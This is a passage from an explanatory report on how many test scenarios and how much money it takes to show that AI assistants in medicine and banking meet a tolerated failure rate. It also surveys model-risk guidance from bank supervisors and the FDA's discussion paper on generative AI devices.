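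A serious change can also go unnoticed when a new version is tested only on its overall miss rate. Suppose the new version always misses one illness that accounts for 0.3% of emergencies and handles everything else correctly. Its miss rate is within the 0.5% limit, but it would miss all 60 patients a year who have that illness, even if the old version had recognised every one. Testers are more likely to notice the change if they run both versions on the same scenarios, including several for each important illness, and read the cases where the verdicts differ.

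Some of those differences will come from the grading. When Hisada and colleagues measured the noise in their own evaluation, regrading changed 7.3% of verdicts. At that rate, a comparison of 598 scenarios would show about 44 apparent changes even if both versions gave identical answers, so doctors would have to check each change. The developer should also keep the same version of the AI grader, or testers won't know whether the assistant or its grader has changed.

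## How the cost grows

Every update to the patient assistant may require another test, so the price of a single test matters. A simple model of it is:

cost of testing one version = n(fw + m(r + g))

Here n is the number of scenarios, f is the share that testers write from scratch, and w is the cost of writing one. Testers run each scenario m times, at a cost of r per run and g for grading the result.

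A stricter limit on the failure rate raises n, and a limit ten times lower makes the total cost about ten times higher. Separate claims for patient groups also multiply n, and they may raise w because testers need specialists, such as obstetricians for scenarios about pregnancy. Frequent updates multiply the total cost by the number of versions. The cost of each retest depends mostly on f, since old scenarios cost nothing to write but may have leaked.

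### What experts and computers cost

Experts can take a long time to write test cases. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, built by 141 physicians. Each case took 8 to 16 hours to write, depending on its difficulty, and another 2 to 4 hours to review. The paper puts the total cost at roughly RMB 1.6 million, which works out at only RMB 40 to 46 an hour, or about $6. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $3.5 million to $4 million. The paper also reports that 262 physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations.

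Each ClinConsensus case has 30 criteria, far more than a test for missed emergencies needs. Simpler work costs less. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote criteria for judging an AI system's medical notes. They averaged 17.7 minutes on each accepted set, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, but most of the cases came from real consultations, so they didn't have to be invented. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians earned $24 an hour for work that included finalising 7,034 draft sets of criteria, at about $2 per set.

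Running a patient conversation is cheap. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports costs of $0.83 to $9.55 per model for 238 conversations containing 948 questions, so even the most expensive model cost about four cents per conversation. AI grading added less than three cents.

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, cost more to test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. On one coding benchmark, the cost ranged from 8 cents to $32 per task, depending on the model and the software around it. An assistant that also searched medical records and booked appointments might therefore have a much higher r.

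### The price of testing the patient assistant

The following unit costs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to multiply.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing a scenario (w) | $100, for one hour of a clinician's time |
| Running a conversation (r) | $0.10 |
| Expert grading (g) | $10, for six minutes |
| AI grading with an expert audit of 10% of answers (g) | $1.05, of which $0.05 is for the AI grader |

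The three scenario counts are 598 for urgent conversations alone, 5,980 for ten patient groups tested separately, and 29,956 for random draws from all conversations. All the scenarios are new, so f = 1.

| Scenarios | Expert grading, one run | AI grading with audit, one run | Expert grading, ten runs | AI grading with audit, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | $65,800 | $60,500 | $120,200 | $66,700 |
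| 5,980 | $658,400 | $604,900 | $1.20 million | $666,800 |
| 29,956 | $3.30 million | $3.03 million | $6.02 million | $3.34 million |

With one run per scenario, writing the scenarios makes up about 90% of the total cost, so AI grading saves only 8%. With ten runs, AI grading saves about 45%, because each scenario then produces ten answers to grade.

The biggest saving, about $3.2 million, comes from testing only urgent conversations instead of sampling from all conversations. Doctors first have to establish how common emergencies are, but reading 10,000 logged conversations at a minute each would cost only about $16,700.

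The fairer test uses about 4,000 urgent scenarios and costs about $440,000 with expert grading. An assistant twice as good as required would usually pass it.

Retesting after updates also adds to the cost. Four tests a year with 598 new scenarios each time cost about $263,000. If the developer could safely reuse the first set for the other three tests, the total would fall to about $84,000.

### Why cheaper AI helps only a little

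The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that prices may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

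Free computing would barely reduce the cost of testing the patient assistant. In the 598-scenario test with AI grading, running the conversations and the AI grader accounts for $90 of the $60,500 total. The rest pays for doctors, whose hourly rates don't fall when computing gets cheaper.

Testers also can't cut r by limiting the assistant's computing, because a test has to give it the same allowance it will have in use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an agent's measured capability changes with the amount of computing it may use.

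Shortening the test doesn't solve the problem either. A Hugging Face article describes how researchers cut one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. That may be good enough for ranking models, but it is four times the assistant's permitted miss rate of 0.5%. For agents, the same article reports that selecting tasks of medium difficulty reduces the number needed by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking.

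Computing used to look like a tighter limit for cars. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019), a paper in the Technical University of Darmstadt's repository, converted the distance needed for a statistical road test into a number of scenarios, and estimated that this was about ten times more than engineers could feasibly simulate. A tenfold fall in the cost of simulation would close that gap if nothing else changed, but it would not supply the representative scenario catalogues and adequate sensor simulation models that the paper also found lacking. Later methods, such as the Michigan group's importance sampling, aim to reduce the number of runs instead of the cost of each one.

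### AI grading with an expert audit

Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of missed emergencies and wrongly fails 1% of correct answers. If the assistant misses one emergency in 200, the measured failure rate will be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true 0.5%.

Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of expert grades to correct this. One version of the estimate is:

estimated failure rate = E + λ(A − a)

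E is the failure rate experts find in the audited sample, a is the rate the AI grader finds in the same sample, and A is the rate it finds in all the scenarios. The weight λ determines how much the AI grades count. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the experts' grades.

Suppose the AI grader fails 84 of 5,980 answers, or 1.40%. Experts audit 600 of the 5,980 and find four failures (0.67%), while the AI grader failed ten of the same 600 (1.67%). The audited sample seems to have a slightly higher failure rate than the full set, so the method lowers the experts' figure. The estimate is 0.40% with λ = 1, which is within the limit, but 0.59% with λ = 0.3, which exceeds it. Testers therefore need to set the rule for choosing λ before they see the results.

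Full weight is a poor choice here. By the variance formula in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, a test with λ = 1 would need about twice as many expert grades as a test that ignored the AI grader, because its false alarms add so much noise. The best weight for this grader is about 0.3. With the best weight and a large set of AI grades, the share of expert grades saved is roughly R², the squared correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts'. For pass-or-fail grades:

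R² = p(1 − p)(s + c − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

Here p is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures the grader catches, c is the share of correct answers it passes, and q is the share of all answers it fails. For the grader above, the savings are:

| True failure rate | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80% |
| 1 in 200 | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, false alarms outnumber the failures the grader catches by more than 100 to one, so its verdicts provide almost no information about the true rate. With a small audit, the method can even do worse than expert grades alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid this, where n is the number of expert grades. With 100 expert grades, the threshold is 0.10, just above the correlation of 0.09 in the last row. Pass-or-fail grades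 are not normally distributed, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

Better graders would help, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*) conclude that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half. It is hard to build a grader more accurate than an assistant that handles 99.5% of emergencies correctly.

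Another method estimates the grader's two error rates and uses them to infer the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this estimate remains unbiased even when the answers used to measure the error rates are a different mix from the test answers. That would let testers measure those rates on a collection of known mistakes. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds prediction-powered inference more precise when the audited answers are a random sample of the test.

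Working backwards is also very sensitive to the grader's false alarm rate. If that rate were 0.8% instead of 1%, the same raw result would give an estimated true failure rate of 0.72% instead of 0.5%. Measuring a 1% false alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 correct answers, far more than the 598 answers that experts could have graded instead.

Rereading the answers that the AI grader fails removes its false alarms, but not the failures it overlooks. In the 598-scenario test, a 10% audit covers 60 answers. If the audit finds no overlooked failures, it rules out only overlooked-failure rates above 4.9%, about ten times the limit. The audited AI grading priced in the table therefore provides weaker evidence than the expert grading.

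To get comparable evidence, testers could run the roughly 710 scenarios calculated earlier for a grader that catches 90 of 100 planted errors. At $10 per planted error, the test would cost about $72,200, more than the $65,800 for expert grading, because writing the extra scenarios costs more than AI grading saves. On a second test with the same scenarios, AI grading would cost about $180 and expert grading about $6,000. AI grading is therefore most useful for repeated runs and for frequent checks between formal tests.

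The audit also needs to keep the AI grader's verdicts from influencing the human graders. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with patients, eight clinicians graded a sample of conversations without seeing the AI grader's scores or the names of the models.

### Shared and bespoke scenarios

If ten developers share one set of 598 scenarios, each pays about $6,000 for the writing instead of $59,800. A regulator can also compare their products directly. The set can serve each developer once, as long as the developers don't reveal it to one another and testers don't make it public.

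Publishing the cases removes that protection. Zheng and colleagues have published only 900 of their 2,500 cases, and researchers can request the rest if they agree to non-commercial use only. But the published cases are all from the easiest of three difficulty levels, so a developer who used only those would get an inflated result.

A shared set may also represent the wrong users. About 60% of the ClinConsensus cases are written for health professionals, not patients. The benchmark also excludes cases on which existing models scored above 50%. This makes it better at telling strong models apart, but it means a model's failure rate on the benchmark doesn't estimate its failure rate with patients.

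Local differences can change whether an answer passes. Hisada and colleagues adapted part of HealthBench to Japan, including a conversation from Brazil about acute chest pain. One translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. After doctors changed it to the Japanese number, 48 of the same 54 passed. A regulator using the translated version could have rejected an assistant for giving patients the right number.

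Adapting a shared set can take much less work than starting again. In the Japanese project, specialists still had to check everything, but they accepted an AI model's proposed wording for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original benchmark, including criteria that deducted points for correct first-aid instructions. Everyone who uses a shared set inherits such errors but can also benefit when someone corrects them.

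For the patient assistant, a regulator could keep a secret national set of emergency scenarios and have each developer add scenarios for its own users and features. Regulators could compare products on the shared set, but testers would still have to weight its results by each product's operational profile.

### Scenarios written by AI

AI can reduce the largest cost. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write criteria for their 823 cases at about $0.02 per set, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. They then compared how outputs from seven product versions ranked under each set of criteria. For the first four versions, rankings based on two clinicians' criteria agreed more with each other than rankings based on the AI's criteria agreed with a clinician's. For the last three, the two levels of agreement were about the same.

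The change happened partly because the product improved. Once most outputs were good, even clinicians found them hard to rank, and their agreement fell. Shah and colleagues also caution that two sets of criteria can produce the same ranking while emphasising different clinical issues. So agreement on which medical note is better doesn't show that AI-written criteria would catch a missed heart attack.

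Whole scenarios are harder to get right than criteria. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) argue in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that people cannot feasibly write a comprehensive set of rare and difficult scenarios for autonomous systems by hand. In their system, which runs on a laptop, one language model writes scenarios and another criticises them. The system then runs the scenarios in simulation and uses the results to write more. This process searches for hazards but does not provide a way to estimate a failure rate.

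If a clinician spent six minutes checking each AI-written scenario for the patient assistant, w would fall from $100 to a little over $10, and the 598-scenario test with expert grading would cost about $12,000. But if the model kept producing the same articulate patient, the 598 scenarios would provide less evidence than 598 varied ones.

Testers can account for some repetition. Suppose clinicians write 168 templates and AI produces ten versions of each, and results for versions of the same template have a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formula, the 1,680 conversations provide about as much evidence as 600 independent ones. Expert writing and grading would cost about $34,000, roughly half the price of writing 598 scenarios individually. But testers need evidence for the assumed correlation, and the templates have to represent real patients.

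Checking AI drafts also takes careful work. Hisada and colleagues found that the drafts tended to add detail, while doctors had to decide which criteria mattered most and remove unsuitable ones. In one draft, the AI inserted the name of a Japanese institution, but the service it referred to didn't exist in Japan.

### Who pays

The developer is the obvious payer because it profits from the product and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it also has an interest in the result. Canvas Medical, which makes the system that Shah and colleagues tested, paid the clinicians who wrote the criteria, and several of the researchers worked for the company. A regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by charging the developer a fee and choosing the scenarios and graders itself.

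It would be wasteful for every hospital or other organisation that deploys the assistant to repeat the full test. Fifty hospitals running 598 new scenarios each would spend about $3.3 million. Because each hospital knows its own patients best, it could instead write 60 scenarios about its local services for about $6,600, including expert grading. That would be enough to catch a wrong emergency number, but not to establish a miss rate of one in 200.

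Public funding would make it easier to keep scenarios secret and use them to test several developers' systems. It would also let outsiders check developers' results. Hugging Face warns that the cost of evaluating agents already excludes many academic groups, journalists and public institutes, leaving much of the work to the companies that build the models.

The number of scenarios depends on the tolerated failure rate, not on how many customers a developer has. The $65,800 test costs less than seven cents per conversation for an assistant with a million conversations a year, but $6.58 per conversation for a new company with 10,000. A regulator that wants small developers to compete could scale its fees to each developer's revenue and still require the same evidence from everyone.

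## How bank supervisors treat machine-learning models

US bank supervisors examine how each bank controls the losses that wrong or misused models could cause, but they don't certify the models. Bankers call such control model risk management, and it is older than the current wave of AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997.

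The OCC and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces the new guidance to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the new text defines a model more narrowly and is more flexible. For example, the agencies asked banks in SR 11-7 to review every model at least once a year, but they set no interval in SR 26-2.

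### What the guidance asks of a bank

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

How much attention a model deserves depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps a bank manage its financial risks or meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material.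 The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it.

Validation is the assessment of whether a model performs as expected. As one main part of it, reviewers judge the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that studying a model's theory is not always practical. Reviewers may instead use interpretability measures, which help explain how a model reaches its results, or compare the model with others. These alternatives matter for machine-learning models, which may predict well without any economic theory to explain why.

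The other component is outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. After release, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validating it, but should consider limiting that use or monitoring it more closely.

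The agencies also call for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. A reviewer who finds a serious fault but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see its code or training data, but the agencies still expect someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate it. Outcomes analysis is especially useful here because the bank can compare a purchased credit score with its own customers' repayments without knowing how the vendor calculated the score.

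The agencies' guidance does not specify how many tests to run. The rigour of testing should match the model's complexity and materiality, and each bank sets the performance thresholds that the guidance mentions.

### Where the guidance stops

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually many or unusually complex models, or with activities beyond traditional community banking.

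Departing from the guidance is not in itself grounds for criticism, so an examiner can't object simply because a bank tested its credit model on too few cases. The examiner could act if the weak testing led to a violation of law or to unsafe lending.

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider these technologies new and fast-changing, so banks have to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends decisions.

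FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes that that language model is still subject to fair lending law, Regulation B and the rules on notifying people of adverse credit decisions. Regulation B prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In FINOS's view, however, banks no longer have a single framework under which to defend such a model.

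The agencies said in April that they would soon issue a request for information about model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted in May that the answers may inform future supervisory expectations. The request was still only a plan in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021) describes an earlier request, in which five agencies asked how institutions used, governed and controlled AI, and what difficulties they had developing and managing it.

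PYMNTS reported in June that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations (*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026), though The Financial Express's sources said regulators were "not yet being prescriptive". State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

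In November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

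Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework is for examiners and sets no requirements for banks. The framework therefore can't require a bank to run a particular number of scenarios. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but banks may adapt them for systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

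### Why loan results can test a credit model

A bank that lends to tens of thousands of people gets a large test set every year. Suppose its model sorts 65,000 new loans into three groups by predicted default rate, and the bank counts the defaults in each group after a year. The last column shows the range in which the count would fall 95% of the time if the predictions were right and borrowers defaulted independently.

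| Predicted default rate | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 400 | 392 | 361 to 439 |
| 3% | 20,000 | 600 | 611 | 553 to 647 |
| 8% | 5,000 | 400 | 520 | 362 to 438 |

The model works well for the first two groups but underestimates the risk of the third. The borrowers' payment records showed this, so nobody had to write scenarios or employ graders. The loans also came from the bank's actual business, so they reflect how often it lends to each kind of borrower.

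Before it uses a new model, the bank can run a similar test by applying the model to old loans whose results it knows, preferably from a different period than the loans used to build the model. SR 26-2 calls this out-of-time testing. The method works because a model built in 2026 could not have affected whether a borrower repaid in 2023.

Loan results have weaknesses too, because borrowers do not default independently. A recession affects many at once. If the default rate in the riskiest group normally varies between 5% and 11% with the economy, this year's 10.4% is unremarkable on its own. The bank has better reason to blame the model because the other two groups defaulted at the predicted rates, and a recession would probably have raised those rates too. More loans from the same year would add little evidence, just like repeated runs of one scenario, so the bank needs loans from other years.

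The bank also doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't tell when the model turns away reliable borrowers. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants, but it would lose money on those loans if the model was right.

When defaults are rare, a bank has few of them to check a model's predictions against. A bank with 200 loans to large companies, each with a predicted default rate of one in 1,000 a year, should expect a default about once in five years. A year without a default rules out, with 95% confidence, only default rates above 1.5%, which is 15 times the prediction. The agencies recognise this and let the approach to outcomes analysis depend on the available data.

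### Why a customer assistant needs scenarios

Suppose the bank introduces an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. Each year 10,000 customers ask it about disputing a card payment, and it wrongly tells one in 100 that they have no right to. These 100 customers may give up. If only five complain, the failure rate calculated from the bank's records will be one in 2,000, which is 20 times too low.

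The guidance excludes the assistant, and would fit it poorly even if it didn't. The assistant gives advice rather than a quantitative estimate, so supervisors have no number to compare with a later event. Someone has to read the conversation and decide whether the advice was correct.

After release, specialists can check the assistant's conversations with customers. If they read 598 randomly chosen conversations about disputed payments and find no wrong advice, the bank can rule out a failure rate above one in 200 with 95% confidence, assuming the specialists overlook nothing. This is better evidence than 598 invented scenarios because the customers are real, but it comes too late for the decision about whether to release the assistant.

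Old conversations between customers and human staff can test the assistant's first reply, but not how the rest of the conversation would have gone. The customer's second message responds to what the employee wrote, and the assistant might have written something else, a problem that doesn't arise with past loans.

Before release, testers have to use scenarios in place of outcomes. The bank is better placed to write them than the developer of the patient assistant, because its call records show how often customers ask about disputed payments, lost cards or missed loan instalments, and how they phrase their questions. Testers can build the operational profile from these records and use simulated customers for the rest of each conversation. After release, the bank can check the profile against real conversations.

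Scenarios can test for discrimination in a way that loan results can't, because no repayment record shows how a lender would have treated the same applicant under a different name. Testers can submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a different ethnicity, and count how often the decisions differ. If 598 pairs produce no difference, the bank can rule out differences in more than one in 200 pairs drawn from the same source. A language model may also vary its decisions on the same application at random, so if differences do appear, testers need to submit some applications twice, unchanged, to see how many are due to chance.

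### The other meaning of "scenario" in banking

Bankers already use the word "scenario" in a different sense, to mean the economic conditions assumed in a stress test, such as unemployment reaching 10% and house prices falling by 30%. The bank uses its models to estimate how much money it would lose under those conditions and whether it would have enough capital left.

A behavioural scenario tests the AI system itself, while a stress test uses models to examine the bank. A few economic scenarios can be enough for a stress test because nobody uses them to estimate how often a model fails. So when a bank reports that it tested its loan system under three scenarios, it may mean three recessions, which would not show how the system treats an applicant who mistypes her income.

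A bank that built a credit model on data from prosperous years can use an economic scenario to see what losses the model predicts in a recession. The bank can check whether that prediction is right only with data on loans from an actual recession.

### Rules in other countries

Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to calculate their required capital with internal models. Like the US guidance, it asks banks to classify models by risk and have them independently validated, without setting a number of tests. But its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs and it makes no exception for generative AI, so a bank may have to treat an AI customer assistant as a model.

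The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, runs a programme called AI Live Testing, in which selected firms try out AI systems under real market conditions with the regulator's support. These trials could supply evidence that neither old records nor scenarios can provide. Before releasing its assistant to everyone, a bank could offer it to a limited number of customers and have specialists read every conversation about a disputed payment. If all the bank's customers together would have 10,000 such conversations a year, a trial with a tenth of them would take about seven months to produce 598.

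Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and explicitly counts AI and machine learning methods as models. Each institution rates its models by risk and uses those ratings to decide how thoroughly to review them. Smaller institutions may apply the guideline in proportion to their size and complexity.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and then choose controls to match. US agencies ask banks to weigh similar factors, but their guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

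The European Union's AI Act, which carries fines for violations, classifies AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. AI used for loans to companies falls outside this category. The provider of a credit scoring system must manage the system's risks, document it, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier.

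These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

The Act goes further than the other countries' guidance by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore has to state something like a tolerable failure rate, which is the starting point for any argument based on test scenarios. The Act does not specify the rate or how confident the provider must be that the system meets it.

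### Principles or thresholds

The best argument for leaving the number open is that the same model can do very different amounts of harm at two banks. Suppose a bank will accept a loss of B dollars a year from its assistant's mistakes. If the assistant answers N relevant questions a year and each wrong answer costs the bank L dollars, the tolerable failure rate and the approximate number of clean scenarios are:

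p = B / (N × L), so n ≈ 3 × N × L / B

A bank with 10,000 questions, a cost of $500 per wrong answer and an accepted loss of $50,000 a year can tolerate an error rate of 1%, for which the exact formula gives 299 scenarios. A bank with 100,000 questions and the same limit on losses needs 2,995. A supervisor who set one of these numbers for both banks would require too many scenarios from the smaller one or too few from the larger one.

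Bank trade groups have also complained that supervision holds banks back. The Consumer Bankers Association argued for "tactical, common-sense enhancements" instead of a comprehensive overhaul (CBA, 2025). It wanted the agencies to clarify how the existing principles apply to AI, and did not ask for an exemption. PYMNTS reports that BPI complained that examiners sometimes apply outdated expectations, and said that regulators should consider the risks of not innovating. The OCC (2026) presented the April revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

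Others think examiners can manage without new rules. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI, even though the guidance excludes it.

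Critics object that banks are left to assess their own models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

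The formula supports the criticism, because the larger bank could cut its requirement from 2,995 scenarios to 299 by deciding to accept ten times the loss. Nothing in SR 26-2 would prevent this. The bank also has reason to count only its own losses. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed business decisions. If a customer wrongly gives up a $500 claim and the bank pays nothing, L is zero and the formula requires no testing. The bank may still face penalties under consumer protection law, but only if someone discovers the mistake.

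Supervisors could require each bank to state, before testing, what failure rate it will tolerate and to show how many test scenarios that rate requires. The bank would have to consider customers' losses as well as its own when setting the rate. Supervisors would then not need to choose the number of scenarios for every bank, and examiners could compare banks with similar assistants and ask why one tolerates ten times as many wrong answers as another.

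## How medical device regulators judge AI

A device that looks for one disease in an image usually gives one of a few answers, so regulators can judge it much as they judge a laboratory test. They can measure its sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The patient assistant's limit of one missed emergency in 200 means a sensitivity of at least 99.5%.

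### How many cases an image reader needs

Suppose a maker has to show that its device's sensitivity is above a minimum p₀, and believes that the true figure is p₁. For an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the minimum, the study needs roughly this many people with the disease:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the minimum sensitivity is 80% and the device actually detects 90% of cases, the study needs about 108 people with the disease. If the device detects only 85%, the study needs about 470. When one patient in five has the disease, the maker must recruit about 540 people at 90% sensitivity and 2,350 at 85%. The same formula gives the number of healthy people needed to test specificity, who are usually easier to find.

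The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The device examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, 819 of whom had results that could be analysed. The device detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (a specificity of 89.5%). The 95% confidence intervals were about 82% to 92% for sensitivity and about 87% to 92% for specificity.

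A study of 819 people was enough because the claim was modest. The device missed 25 of 198 cases, about one in eight, which is 25 times the miss rate allowed for the patient assistant. Diabetic eye disease usually develops over years, so the next screening may catch a missed case, but a missed heart attack may kill the patient before anyone catches it. The trial population was also easy to define because every input was a retinal photograph from a person with diabetes.

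### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told the site that none of them used generative AI. This seems to contradict a report by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the FDA cleared a device from the company UpDoc with a language model function in December 2025. The FDA may not count UpDoc's device as generative because it follows a fixed protocol underneath, even though it holds a conversation.

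The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the FDA, it does not set out what evidence future applications will need or settle whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it describes.

The FDA, in a passage that Eglovitch quotes, doubts that developers can practically test a representative sample when users may write almost anything and the device may give so many different answers. This is a good reason not to try to cover every input, but a weaker reason to reject random sampling. If testers can draw urgent conversations at random from real use, 598 results without a miss rule out a miss rate above one in 200, however many different messages patients could write. The wide range of possible messages matters because it makes a representative sample hard to obtain before the product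 has users.

### The risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid that describes software by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The levels of independence are giving general information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the examples that Innolitics reports, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

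The patient assistant would rank near the top of the consequences axis, and adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer would not lower its ranking. The FDA would consider whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information may end by telling the patient what to do. The agency would also treat unnecessary referrals as harmful.

The grid cannot yet be used to work out how many scenarios a device needs, because it has no tolerable failure rate for each region. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the regions relate to the three existing risk classes for devices. The failure rates below are invented to show how many scenarios each would require at 95% confidence.

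| Function | Tolerated failure rate | Scenarios needed, all passed |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on a mild rash | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Telling urgent patients to seek emergency care | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Starting stroke treatment without a doctor | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Fixed regions could create abrupt jumps between these requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that manufacturers might design products around the boundaries instead of the risks, and it asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also argues that software for patients is not automatically riskier than software for doctors, since some patient software only gathers information for a later appointment. The FDA could avoid the jumps by asking each developer to justify a failure rate for its own product, but it would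 then have to check those justifications.

### Ten elements of a benchmark

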